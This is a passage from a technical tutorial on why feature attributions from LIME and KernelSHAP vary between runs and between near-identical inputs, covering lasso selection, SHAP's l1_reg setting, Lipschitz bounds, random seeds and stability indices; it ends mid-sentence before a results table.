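The lasso replaces the squared penalty with $\lambda|\beta|$. In the one-feature case, this moves the coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, $\lambda/(2s)$, or sets it to zero if its absolute value is smaller than that. With $s=100$ and $\lambda=10$, the amount is 0.05, so an unpenalised coefficient of 0.06 becomes 0.01 and one of 0.04 becomes 0. A feature whose unpenalised coefficient varies around 0.05 between runs therefore appears in about half of them.

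The lasso score changes gradually near this threshold. The jump occurs when a program uses the lasso only to choose features and then refits the model on those features without a penalty. A feature just above the threshold then gets its full coefficient of about 0.05, while one just below gets zero. Top-$k$ selection has the same effect, except that its threshold depends on the competing features.

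A common way to find the top $k$ features is least-angle regression (LARS), which adds features one at a time. It starts with all coefficients at zero and finds the feature most correlated with the output. It increases that feature's coefficient until a second feature is equally correlated with the residual, the part of the output that the fit has not yet reproduced. It then moves both coefficients together until a third feature is equally correlated, and so on. With a small modification, LARS computes the lasso solution for every penalty strength.

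*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) shows that the order in which features enter can change from sample to sample. Its test function is $y=x_1+0.75x_2+0.7x_3$, with independent, normally distributed features and no noise. In repeated samples of 1,000 points, $x_1$ always entered first, but $x_3$ entered before $x_2$ in about 20% of them. Ordinary least squares would recover all three coefficients exactly from any of these samples.

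The error arises because LARS compares $x_2$ and $x_3$ while the residual still contains most of the output. When the second feature is about to enter, the residual is roughly $0.75x_1+0.75x_2+0.7x_3$. The average product of a feature and this residual is 0.75 for $x_2$ and 0.70 for $x_3$, a gap of 0.05. With 1,000 points, chance correlations with the rest of the residual give that gap a standard error of about 0.057. A normal approximation then predicts that $x_3$ enters before $x_2$ in 19% of samples, close to the observed rate. With 10,000 points, the prediction falls to about 0.3%.

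### Choosing the number of perturbations with S-LIME

S-LIME, short for Stabilized-LIME, is a different method from Gaudel and colleagues' s-LIME. It uses this reasoning to decide when there are enough perturbations. At each LARS step, the program takes the two leading candidates and computes their average products with the residual, $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$. It accepts the leader if

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat v}{n}}$$

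where $\hat v$ is the variance across perturbations of the difference between the two products, and $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The factor of 2 is there because the question is whether a rerun would choose the same feature, and the rerun would have its own sampling error.

If the step fails, the program estimates how many perturbations would settle it. Let $z$ be the observed gap divided by the square root in the formula. The new number is

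$$n'=n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z}\right)^2$$

and the selection starts again with the larger sample. In the example with three features, $\hat v$ is about 3.2. An observed gap of 0.05 at 1,000 points gives $z\approx0.62$, so the program asks for about 7,000.

This estimate is noisy. Observed gaps of 0.01 and 0.1 are both within one standard error of the true gap, but the program would request about 175,000 perturbations for the first and 1,750 for the second. The user therefore caps the number of perturbations. If the program needs more than the cap allows, it runs once more at the cap without testing and returns the result. A tie between two equally important features ends this way, so the user should record whether the program reached the cap.

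The test also compares only the top two candidates at each step. Zhou and colleagues describe a stricter version that compares the top candidate with all the others, but they did not use it because they saw no loss of performance without it. Passing the test at every step does not guarantee that the whole list will repeat. If five steps each have an independent 5% chance of changing, about 23% of reruns will differ in at least one step.

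The main experiment used LIME and S-LIME to explain a random forest that classifies breast tumours from 30 features. LIME used 1,000 perturbations with lasso selection, and S-LIME could use up to 10,000. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity across 20 explanations of one tumour.

| Length of list | LIME | S-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
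| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

LIME always ranked the same two features highest but did not always put the same one first. A top-1 similarity of 0.61 corresponds to 15 runs with one feature first and 5 with the other. S-LIME still varied in fifth place, where two features had nearly equal effects. Across 50 tumours the improvement was smaller, with top-5 similarity rising from 0.80 to 0.84.

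S-LIME made a larger difference for a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 24 hours of hospital records. LIME treats the 25 measurements at each hour as separate features, 600 in all. With a cap of 100,000 perturbations, S-LIME raised the top-5 similarity from 0.26 to 1.00 for one patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for another. The type of model matters too. On the breast-cancer data, LIME's top-5 similarity was only 0.18 for a support-vector machine, and S-LIME raised it to 0.67 with the same cap.

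These comparisons give S-LIME up to 10 or 100 times as many perturbations as LIME, and the paper does not test ordinary LIME with an equally large sample. The results therefore show that more perturbations stabilise the selection, but not how much sampling the adaptive rule saves compared with a large fixed sample. The LIME figures are also for lasso selection, which is optional in the current LIME library. The library's automatic setting adds features one at a time for lists of up to six, and for longer lists it ranks them by a fit that includes all the features.

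Runs can also agree with each other and still rank the inputs incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested a formula with five inputs, two of which, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have nearly equal effects at the chosen point. They identify $x_1$ as the stronger, but the formula's slope there is about 10.9 for $x_1$ and 11.3 for $x_2$. S-LIME chose the same one of the two in all 20 runs, which would give a Jaccard similarity of 1 whether or not that input was the stronger.

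### What happens to the credit of dropped SHAP features

In KernelSHAP, dropping features also changes the scores of those that remain, because the attributions still have to add up to the prediction minus the baseline. When the regression includes all coalitions, the change has a simple form. For any scores $\beta$ with the correct total, KernelSHAP's weighted squared error equals

$$\text{error}(\phi)+\frac{d-1}{d}\sum_{i\in D}(\beta_i-\phi_i)^2$$

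where $\phi$ is the vector of exact Shapley values. The best fit with some scores fixed at zero is therefore the one closest to $\phi$. It adds up the exact values of the dropped features and divides the sum equally among the features that remain, whether or not those features interact with the dropped ones.

Suppose a program keeps 10 of 11 features, and the two weakest have Shapley values of 0.031 and 0.030. If it drops the weaker one, their reported values become 0.034 and 0. If sampling noise makes it drop the other, the values become 0 and 0.033. A difference of 0.001 between the features has grown to more than 0.03, and either feature can rank higher.

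The shift can be much larger when there are many small contributions. If a program drops 40 features with a Shapley value of 0.01 each, it has to distribute 0.40 among the ten it keeps. With an even split, a feature with an exact value of 0.05 gets 0.09. When the coalitions are sampled at random, the redistribution also varies from run to run.

Feature selection works well when the dropped features have no effect. In the three-feature game, keeping two features should remove feature 3, which the model ignores. The exact scores stay at (0.5, 0.5, 0), the noise in feature 3's score disappears, and with 100 draws the standard error for the other two falls from 0.065 to 0.061. Keeping only one feature forces a choice between two equal ones, so the scores become either (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0).

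### The l1_reg setting in the SHAP library

The *l1_reg* setting controls this selection in the library's KernelExplainer. SHAP's documentation describes the procedure as a debiased lasso: the lasso chooses the features, and a regression without the penalty then computes their scores. Geada, in *Compare the three regularization choices in original repo*, an entry in Red Hat's issue tracker, lists three selection routines in the code, which correspond to these options:

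- *num_features(k)* keeps a fixed number of features. The number is the same in every run, but the features may change.
- *aic* and *bic* let the data determine the number. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a cost of 2 per feature to a measure of misfit. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds the natural logarithm of the number of data rows, about 7.6 for 2,000 rows, so it tends to keep fewer features.
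- A decimal number sets the lasso penalty directly. Its effect depends on the units of the model's output, so a value that suits probabilities may do almost nothing for house prices in dollars.

The former default, *auto*, used AIC to select features when the program had evaluated less than 20% of the possible coalitions, and applied no selection otherwise. Reducing the sample budget could therefore change the method as well as the amount of noise. With 13 features, the default budget of 2,074 samples covered 25% of coalitions, so *auto* applied no selection, but it did if the budget was reduced to 1,600.

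The default has been *num_features(10)* since SHAP version 0.47.0, which the release notes date to 5 March 2025. The list of changes for that version does not include it. A much earlier SHAP warning, preserved in a demonstration from Contextual AI, a toolkit for explaining models, gave 0.29 as the version in which the default would change. The table shows both rules at the default sample budget.

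| Features | Share of coalitions evaluated | Former default | Default since 0.47.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | No selection | Keeps all 9 |
| 11 | 100% | No selection | Keeps 10, sets 1 to zero |
| 13 | 25% | No selection | Keeps 10, sets 3 to zero |
| 15 | 6% | AIC chooses the number | Keeps 10, sets 5 to zero |
| 50 | Almost none | AIC chooses the number | Keeps 10, sets 40 to zero |

The entry for 11 features is inferred from the documentation, in which only *auto* depends on the share of coalitions evaluated. The fixed limit of ten features should therefore apply even after full enumeration, when there is no sampling noise to remove. A user can check an installed version by explaining a linear model in which all 11 features matter and seeing whether one of them gets a score of zero.

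Upgrading to version 0.47.0 or later, or switching between tools, can thus change the explanations of an unchanged model. The documentation of Seldon's KernelSHAP wrapper still gives *auto* as the default for *l1_reg*, as does *Original Feature Importance Explainer (Kernel SHAP) Demo*, from the software company H2O.ai. Anyone comparing explanations from different systems should set *l1_reg* explicitly and record its value.

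### Comparing explanations with and without regularisation

The fairest comparison uses the same coalitions or perturbations for both fits, so that only the penalty or selection rule differs. In KernelSHAP, setting *l1_reg* to 0 or *False* turns selection off, according to Seldon's documentation. The analyst should then repeat both fits with several random seeds.

A score of zero needs particular care, because a feature that selection drops in every run shows no spread. Suppose that fits without feature selection give two features scores of 0.031 and 0.030, each with a standard error of 0.01. These scores are too close to distinguish, even if the default output shows one feature and omits the other. The share of runs that select each feature is more informative than any single run's list. A feature selected in half of the runs is near the cut-off, and the analyst can either use more samples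 or report both candidates.

For LIME, increasing the number of perturbations can reveal heavy shrinkage. Doubling the number roughly doubles the signal $s$. With $\lambda=1$, raising $s$ from 0.5 to 1 increases the share of a coefficient that remains after shrinkage from 33% to 50%, while raising $s$ from 100 to 200 increases it only from 99.0% to 99.5%. Coefficients that keep growing in size as perturbations are added are therefore a sign that the penalty is shrinking them heavily.

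A second check is to refit the surrogate without the penalty. If the coefficients become very large and change sign between runs, the perturbations did not determine them, and the small, steady scores in the original explanation came mostly from the penalty.

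## Why nearly identical inputs can receive different attributions

Two nearly identical inputs can receive different explanations because their exact attributions differ, because each explanation has its own sampling error, or both. If $e(x)=\hat\phi(x)-\phi(x)$ is the error in the explanation of $x$, then

$$\hat\phi(x)-\hat\phi(x')=\underbrace{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}_{\text{true difference}}+e(x)-e(x')$$

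The true difference between the two attributions depends on the model and on how the attribution is defined. If the two runs are independent and a feature's score has standard error $s$ in each, then $e(x)-e(x')$ has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,s$ for that feature, however close the inputs are.

### How far an exact Shapley value can move

A model has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs:

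$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

This also limits how much the exact Shapley values can change. Take a coalition $S$ and one background row, and fill the absent features of both inputs from that row. The two completed inputs now differ only in the features of $S$, so they are no further apart than $x$ and $x'$, and their outputs differ by at most $L\lVert x-x'\rVert$. Averaging over the background rows gives the same limit for $v(S)$. A marginal contribution is the difference between two such values, which can move in opposite directions, so it changes by at most twice as much. A Shapley value is a weighted average of marginal contributions with weights that add up to 1. Therefore

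$$|\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')|\le 2L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The Euclidean distance between the two explanations, each a vector of $d$ scores, is at most $2\sqrt d\,L\lVert x-x'\rVert$. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proved this for explanations that set absent features to zero. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) also proved it for explanations that fill in absent features from background data.

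Suppose $L=1$ and two applicants are 0.001 apart. Each exact Shapley value can differ between them by at most 0.002. But if each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, two independent runs typically differ by about 0.028 through noise alone, which is 14 times the largest possible true difference. Reducing that noise to 0.002 would take about 200 times as many samples. For applicants who are 0.1 apart, the limit is 0.2, so the same noise matters much less.

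The limit is conservative. If the inputs differ in only one feature, for example, no Shapley value can change by more than $L$ times the distance between them. For the feature that differs, only one of the two values in each marginal contribution can change. For any other feature, both can change, but only in the half of the orders where the differing feature comes before it.

Lin and colleagues checked their result on logistic regression, where $L$ is a quarter of the length of the coefficient vector, or about 1.48 for coefficients of 5, 0, 3 and 1. They moved 50 test inputs by distances of up to 2, with 50 random directions at each distance, and the changes in the Shapley values stayed below the limit. When they multiplied the coefficients by a constant, the largest of these changes scaled in proportion, as the theory predicts.

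Another experiment tested whether smoother models have more robust explanations. Neural networks were trained with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower $L$. On a wine-quality dataset with 11 features, more weight decay led to smaller differences between the explanations of neighbouring inputs, with little effect on accuracy. One version of this experiment evaluated all 2,048 coalitions and filled absent features with fixed values. It had no sampling error, so the improvement must have come from the model.

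The limit $2L$ holds only if both inputs use the same background data. Some SHAP variants fill absent features with values that are likely given the present features, so the replacement values change with the input. Lin and colleagues show that $L$ then becomes $L+2BM$, where $B$ is the largest absolute output of the model and $M$ measures how fast the distribution of replacement values can change. For standardised, normally distributed features of which two have a correlation of 0.9, their formula gives $M\approx1.54$. With $L=B=1$, each Shapley value could then change by up to 8.2 times the distance between the inputs, rather than twice that distance. This is again a worst case. With perfect correlation the formula gives infinity, although the measured changes were finite.

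*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) has a comparable result for a version of LIME that draws continuous perturbations. The paper gives the Lipschitz constant of the explanations as the model's largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the perturbations. Halving the spread makes the explanation more local but doubles how much it can change between neighbouring inputs.

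### When the model itself jumps

A decision tree has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output can jump when a feature crosses a threshold. Its Shapley values can jump too, even if the prediction stays the same.

Suppose a bank's model approves customers of less than two years if they have sufficient savings, and longer-standing customers if they have a good payment history. Two applicants have both, but one has been a customer for 1.99 years and the other for 2.01. The only background row is a customer of one year with insufficient savings and a poor payment history. The model approves both applicants, with these exact Shapley values:

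| Applicant | Years as a customer | Savings | Payment history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.99 years | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.01 years | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The explanations are 0.71 apart and the inputs only 0.02 apart, a ratio of about 35. More samples would not reduce this ratio, because the attributions are already exact. The difference between the explanations is also informative, because payment history plays no part in the decision for the newer customer.

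A random forest averages many trees, which makes the individual jumps in its output smaller but more numerous. If one tree in a forest of 100 changes its vote from 0 to 1 between two inputs that are 0.001 apart, the output changes by 0.01, which is still 10 times the distance between the inputs.

Khan and colleagues handle jumps by measuring explainer astuteness, the probability that two inputs within a distance $r$ of each other have explanations no more than $\lambda$ times as far apart as the inputs. If a model has a single threshold in the middle of a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 0.5% of pairs up to 0.01 apart straddle the threshold. The other 99.5% have identical explanations, but a search for the worst pair would select one that straddles the threshold.

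Khan and colleagues prove that if a model satisfies the Lipschitz condition for most neighbouring inputs, most of its SHAP explanations satisfy the corresponding limit. The guaranteed share can be lower for explanations because SHAP also evaluates the model on inputs with absent features replaced, and the output of a model that is smooth on realistic data may change abruptly on those artificial inputs.

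### Jumps that come from the explanation method

With LIME's default binning, a coefficient compares the average output in the applicant's bin with that in the other three, so it can jump at a bin boundary even when the model is smooth. Suppose a model's output equals the share of people in the training data who earn less than the applicant, so that it rises steadily from 0 to 1. With many perturbations, a negligible penalty and no effect of the other features, the coefficients are:

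| Applicant's income | Average output in that bin | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.125 | −0.50 |
| Second quarter | 0.375 | −0.17 |
| Third quarter | 0.625 | +0.17 |
| Highest quarter | 0.875 | +0.50 |

The model gives almost equal outputs for an applicant who earns a dollar less than the median and one who earns a dollar more. But the two fall in different bins, so in LIME's explanations income lowers the prediction for one and raises it for the other. Two applicants at opposite ends of the same bin get the same coefficient, although their outputs differ by almost 0.25. Binning causes the jump at the median, so adding perturbations only estimates it more precisely, while turning binning off removes it.

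Feature selection can also give two nearly identical applicants different attributions, since a tiny difference between them can decide which feature falls below the cut-off and gets a score of zero.

KernelSHAP can also treat two nearly identical inputs differently when only one of them has a feature value that matches every background row. Replacing that value with a background value changes nothing, so the feature's Shapley value is zero, and the *shap* library's KernelExplainer can leave it out of the regression. SHAP's documentation lists a method, *varying_groups*, that finds the remaining features.

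Suppose a dataset has 12 features and every background row has unpaid fees of zero. For an applicant without unpaid fees, the library has only 11 features to vary, few enough for the default budget to cover every coalition. For a neighbour who owes one dollar, it has 12 and evaluates only about half of the coalitions. The exact attributions barely differ for a smooth model, but only the neighbour's explanation has an error from sampling coalitions. This difference is most likely with sparse data, where many features are zero in every background row.

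### Using the same random draws for both inputs

An analyst can reduce the noise in a comparison by explaining both inputs with the same coalitions and background rows. If a feature's score has standard error $s$ for each input and the errors have correlation $\rho$, the difference between the two scores has standard error

$$s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

Independent draws have $\rho=0$. With $s=0.02$, a correlation of 0.99 lowers the standard error of the difference from 0.028 to 0.0028.

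For permutation sampling and a smooth model, shared draws also limit how far apart the two estimates can be. Each marginal contribution for $x$ is paired with one for $x'$ that uses the same coalition and background rows, and the two differ by at most $2L\lVert x-x'\rVert$. The estimated scores are averages of these contributions, so the same bound applies to them. In the example with $L=1$ and a distance of 0.001, the estimated scores can't differ by more than 0.002, even with a single feature order.

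KernelSHAP's scores are also linear in the values $v(S)$ if the coalitions are fixed and there is no feature selection. Small changes in $v(S)$ then cause proportionally small changes in the scores, although an ill-conditioned sample of coalitions can magnify them. In a linear model, using the same background rows for both applicants shifts a feature's score by the same amount for each, so the background error cancels exactly in the difference between their scores.

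Using the same random draws for two inputs does not make either explanation more accurate. Suppose two applicants both have the three-feature game used throughout, with exact values of (0.5, 0.5, 0). If we explain both with the same single random order, both get (1, 0, 0) or both get (0, 1, 0). The difference between the explanations is correctly zero, but each is wrong by 0.5 in two of its scores. Shared draws are useful for comparing inputs but cannot show whether either explanation is reliable.

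Sharing coalitions also depends on the seed, which sets where the program's sequence of random numbers starts. If a program sets the seed once and explains two applicants in turn, the second gets later numbers in the sequence and therefore different coalitions. The analyst has to reset the seed before each explanation or store and reuse the coalitions. Resetting is not enough if one applicant matches the background in some feature, because the regressions then have different numbers of features and the same random numbers produce different coalitions.

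### What a fixed seed controls

A fixed seed makes a calculation repeatable because it produces the same sample every time, but it does not bring the estimate closer to the exact answer. With one random order and a fixed seed, the three-feature game might give (1, 0, 0) on every run, although the standard error across possible seeds is still 0.5.

The seed may not control all the random choices. SHAP's documentation for KernelExplainer describes a *seed* parameter "for reproducibility", but the constructor's signature does not name it and could accept it only through a catch-all for extra arguments. The documentation therefore does not establish that the seed affects the coalitions.

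Hwang and colleagues report that their seed for choosing coalitions in KernelSHAP had no effect when the program evaluated only a subset of them. In their main experiments, this affected the German credit data, which has 16 features and more than 65,000 coalitions, because the program could evaluate only 1,024. Their other three datasets have at most ten features, so the program could evaluate every coalition and did not need to sample. A separate seed for choosing background rows did work. They do not claim that a seed controls the *shap* library's permutation method.

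The R package *kernelshap* ignored the user's seed when it chose background rows at random, until version 0.9.1 fixed this in September 2025, according to its change log (ModelOriented, 2025). Version 0.9.0, two months earlier, had corrected the kernel weights, which changed some scores slightly. Reproducing an old explanation can therefore require the same package version as well as the same seed.

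Parallel computation adds another complication because each process has its own random-number sequence. Seldon's *shap wrappers* include a KernelExplainer wrapper that fixes the seed when it creates the explainer in a separate process.

Because of these differences, testing a seed is safer than relying on the documentation. The analyst can explain one input twice with the same seed and twice with different seeds, using enough features that the budget does not cover every coalition. If the runs with the same seed differ, the seed does not control all of the randomness. If the runs with different seeds are identical, the seed probably has no effect. When a package ignores its own seed, setting NumPy's global seed immediately before each explanation may work, and the same test will show whether it does.

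### The 2018 robustness experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the neighbour with the largest ratio of explanation distance to input distance, allowing each feature to change by at most 0.1. They used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial point based on earlier results. They limited each search to 200 explanations, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which were slower.

One study used LIME and SHAP to explain random forests on standard tabular datasets, with up to 200 test points per dataset. Two extremely similar inputs from the Boston housing data received considerably different explanations. Small continuous changes made little sense for COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset with categorical features, so the study compared real people in a test set of about 600. It also compared seven explanation methods on a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. Adding a little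 noise to an image hardly changed the predicted probability but changed the explanations considerably, especially those from LIME and from occlusion, which hides parts of the image in turn.

"On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods" (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) concludes that methods such as LIME and SHAP, which query the model on perturbed inputs, are less robust than methods that use its gradients. Sampling noise could account for part of this gap, because gradient methods draw no random samples. The experiments did not rerun the methods on an unchanged input, so they cannot separate this noise from changes in the model's behaviour. The smaller search budget for LIME and SHAP cannot explain the gap, since a shorter search tends to find smaller ratios of explanation change to input change.

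Noise affects the ratio more when the search ends closer to the original point. With ten features, a random point within the search limits is typically about 0.18 from the original. If one feature's score has a standard error of 0.02 in each run, noise adds about 0.15 to the ratio for that feature at this distance. At a distance of 0.001, the same noise gives a ratio of 28. Even without noise, jumps in a random forest's predictions would produce large ratios.

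Some of the paper's findings do not depend on sampling. Occlusion hides the same parts of the image every time, so its explanations changed because the model responded differently. A saliency map, which uses the model's gradient, also changed markedly between two photographs that looked almost the same, while the predicted probability moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307. An exact explanation can therefore change markedly even when the prediction barely changes.

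Whether such a change is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that someone debugging a model may want to see everything that influences the output, including unstable effects. Someone using the model to understand the underlying subject needs the factors that matter consistently across similar inputs. If the bank's two customers received the same explanation despite being on opposite sides of the two-year threshold, a person checking the model would not see the rule.

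### Comparing neighbours with reruns

To find out whether two inputs really have different explanations, the analyst can explain each one several times with independent random draws. Let $\hat\phi_r(x)$ be the explanation of $x$ in run $r$, and let a bar denote an average over all pairs of different runs, or over all pairings of a run for $x$ with a run for $x'$. The test statistic is

$$T=\overline{\lVert\hat\phi_r(x)-\hat\phi_s(x')\rVert^2}-\frac12\left(\overline{\lVert\hat\phi_r(x)-\hat\phi_s(x)\rVert^2}+\overline{\lVert\hat\phi_r(x')-\hat\phi_s(x')\rVert^2}\right)$$

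On average, noise adds the same amount to the distance between the two inputs' explanations as to the average distance between reruns. Subtracting the second distance from the first cancels the noise, so $T$ estimates the squared distance between the two inputs' average explanations.

Suppose five runs give applicant A scores of 0.30, 0.34, 0.31, 0.35 and 0.30 for one feature. Applicant B gets 0.33, 0.29, 0.32, 0.36 and 0.31, and applicant C gets 0.41, 0.38, 0.40, 0.43 and 0.39.

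| Comparison | Mean squared difference between inputs | Mean squared difference between reruns | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | −0.0002 |
| A and C | 0.0075 | 0.0009 | 0.0065 |

The attributions for A and B differ no more than those from two reruns of the same applicant. For A and C, the estimated difference is the square root of $T$, or about 0.08.

A permutation test shows how easily chance could produce such a result. The analyst pools the ten runs, splits them into two groups of five in every possible way, and computes $T$ for each split. None of the 126 splits gives a larger $T$ than the real grouping of A and C, so the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.8%. With three runs per input, there are only ten splits, so the p-value cannot fall below 10%.

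Each run should draw new background rows if the rows are a random sample from a larger dataset, and reuse the same rows if they are the chosen reference.

A large $T$ shows that the average explanations differ but does not identify the cause. The analyst can repeat the test without feature selection and, for LIME, without binning. If the difference remains, evaluating the model at points between the two inputs, including with some features replaced by background values, can reveal a jump in its output.

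An analyst can detect much smaller differences by using the same coalitions and background rows for both inputs within each run, and drawing new ones for the next run. Suppose five runs give differences of 0.0018, 0.0016, 0.0019, 0.0017 and 0.0015 for one feature. The mean is 0.0017 with a standard error of about 0.00007, so the exact scores almost certainly differ. Two independently sampled explanations, each with a standard error of 0.02, would not reveal this difference. If a user saw them differ by 0.03, almost all of that gap would be sampling noise.

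When the neighbour comes from a search for the largest ratio, the test needs new explanation runs for both inputs. The search tends to select neighbours whose ratios are inflated by random sampling error, so reusing its explanations would bias the test.

If an input has many neighbours at different distances, an analyst can also plot the difference between explanations against the distance between inputs. Lin and colleagues plotted the largest difference at each distance and used the line's value at distance zero to estimate the effect of sampling background rows. That value fell as they used more samples, while the slope, which reflects the model and the definition of the attribution, stayed the same.

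## Detecting instability by repeating the explanation

Repeated runs can also show whether the explanation of a single input is stable enough to use. The analyst needs only enough computing time to explain the same input several times, not the exact Shapley values or access to the model's internals.

### A rerun protocol

The analyst keeps the saved model, input, sample budget, feature-selection rule and software version fixed while changing one source of randomness at a time.

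| Changes between runs | Stays fixed | What the spread measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coalitions, feature orders or LIME perturbations | Model and background rows | Error from the limited sample budget |
| Background rows | Model and coalitions | Error from using a sample of a larger dataset |
| Coalitions and background rows | Model | All the variation from the explanation method |
| Training seed | Coalitions and background rows | Differences between trained models |

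Each run needs a new seed for the source of randomness being tested, because a fixed seed produces the same sample every time. Patel derived every seed from the input and the run number, which makes each explanation reproducible regardless of how the program divides the work among processors.

The analyst should save the full vector of attributions from each run, because a chart of the top features omits those just below the cut-off, which are the most likely to enter it on the next run. Each original feature should also have a single score. Many models receive a category such as occupation as a set of 0-or-1 columns, one per occupation, and explaining those columns separately would split its score. Patel's random forest used 106 encoded columns, but the explainers worked with the 12 original features.

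A handful of runs can reveal severe instability but cannot rule out a milder form. Suppose one run in ten gives a top-three list that differs from the usual one. Five runs will all show the usual list 59% of the time, and 20 runs will do so 12% of the time. If five runs agree, the true share of deviating runs could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. After 20 matching runs, that limit falls to 14%.

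### Five runs of one explanation

Suppose a model gives an applicant a score of 0.72 and the average output on the background data is 0.30. Five SHAP runs with new coalitions and background rows might give these attributions, if the average output stays the same:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
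| Income | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.200 | 0.016 | 5 |
| Debt | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.120 | 0.016 | 5 |
| Age | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 3 |
| Savings | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.016 | 2 |
| Years as a customer | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.004 | 0.013 | 0 |

Income and debt rank first and second in every run. Income's score varies more than age's, but its lead is large enough to keep it first. Age ranks third in three runs and savings in two, and their mean scores differ by only 0.004. The analyst could report that income and debt matter most and that age and savings are too close to rank.

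The score for years as a customer changes sign between runs. A user who saw only run 2 might conclude that the applicant's time with the bank raised the score, while one who saw only run 5 might conclude the opposite. The runs support neither conclusion and show only that the effect is small.

Six of the ten pairs of runs have different top-three lists. Each of these pairs has a Jaccard similarity of 0.5, so the average over all ten pairs is 0.7. The Euclidean distance between two explanations does not reliably show whether their top-three lists match. Runs 4 and 5 are the furthest apart, at 0.068, but have the same top three, while runs 1 and 2 are only 0.04 apart and have different lists. An analyst should therefore compare the scores, the lists, or both, depending on which people will use.

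### Two stability indices for LIME

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two measures for repeated LIME runs. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether the runs select the same features. If $m$ runs each select $p$ features, and $F_a$ is the set selected in run $a$, then

$$\mathrm{VSI}=\frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\frac{|F_a\cap F_b|}{p}$$

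The paper multiplies the result by 100. If each run in the table above had kept only its top three features, four pairs would share all three and six would share two, for a VSI of 80. The value depends on how many of the available features each run keeps. Picking 7 of 20 features at random gives an average VSI of 35, and keeping all 20 gives 100 no matter how much the scores vary.

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the coefficients themselves. For every run that selects a feature, the program computes a 95% confidence interval around its coefficient:

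$$\hat\beta\pm1.96\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta)}$$

The program computes the variance by applying a formula for weighted ridge regression to that run's perturbations. For each feature, it then finds the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, and it averages these shares over the features. A CSI of 100 means every pair of intervals overlaps.

Coefficients can vary substantially between runs even when the CSI is high. Suppose a coefficient has a true value of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.1, and the intervals have the correct width. Its estimated sign will be wrong in about 31% of runs. But two intervals fail to overlap only if the estimates are more than 3.92 standard errors apart, which happens in about 0.6% of pairs, so the CSI would be about 99.

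CSI falls when the coefficients vary more than the formula predicts. This happens with a narrow kernel because the formula divides by the number of perturbations, even if most have almost no weight. In the earlier example where 5,000 perturbations carried as much information as 30, a fit without a penalty would have intervals roughly 13 times too narrow, and only about 17% of pairs would overlap. This helps explain why CSI rose with kernel width in the OptiLIME experiments of Visani and colleagues.

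In a 2020 paper, Visani and colleagues tested both indices on a gradient-boosted model of credit risk with 20 features, trained on loan data from several Italian financial institutions. For one customer, they ran LIME 10 times with seven features per explanation. One setting gave consistent explanations and high values on both indices. A poor choice of kernel width and ridge penalty gave a different regression each time, which the indices detected. Each check took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop. They keep the two indices separate because either can be low while the other is high.

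### How far down the ranking holds

VSI gives one number for the whole list, but the top of a ranking is often more reliable than the rest. The measure called $k$-stability, from Conti and colleagues, looks for the point where the order stops being reliable. The program runs the explainer many times and estimates the distribution of each feature's score. It ranks the features by their average scores and measures how far apart two distributions $p$ and $q$ are:

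$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p(x),q(x))\,dx}{\int\max(p(x),q(x))\,dx}$$

The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features whose distributions are all at least a chosen distance apart. Conti and colleagues use a threshold of 0.9. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, a distance of 0.9 requires means about 2.7 standard deviations apart. If the scores are also independent, a single run reverses the order of the two features about 3% of the time.

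The definition compares only features within the top $k$. In the table of five runs, income, debt and age are well separated, so $k$ is 3, even though savings takes age's place in two runs. The definition also means $k$ is never below 1, because a single feature has nothing to be compared with. In the three-feature game, permutation sampling gives $k=1$ although features 1 and 2 are exactly tied for first place.

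The analyst can check whether membership of the list is reliable by using the group version of the test in the paper's appendix, which compares every feature in the group with every feature outside it. Income and debt pass as a group of two, but adding age makes the group fail because age and savings overlap. A larger group can be more reliable than a smaller one. When Conti and colleagues used LIME to explain a random forest for customer churn, the top six features formed a separate group for about 60% of inputs and the top four for only about 30%.

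Their main test used four datasets, with 50 inputs from each and 50 runs per input. It compared SHAP, LIME, random scores and DiCE, a method based on altered inputs that change the prediction. These are the results for SHAP and LIME on random forests:

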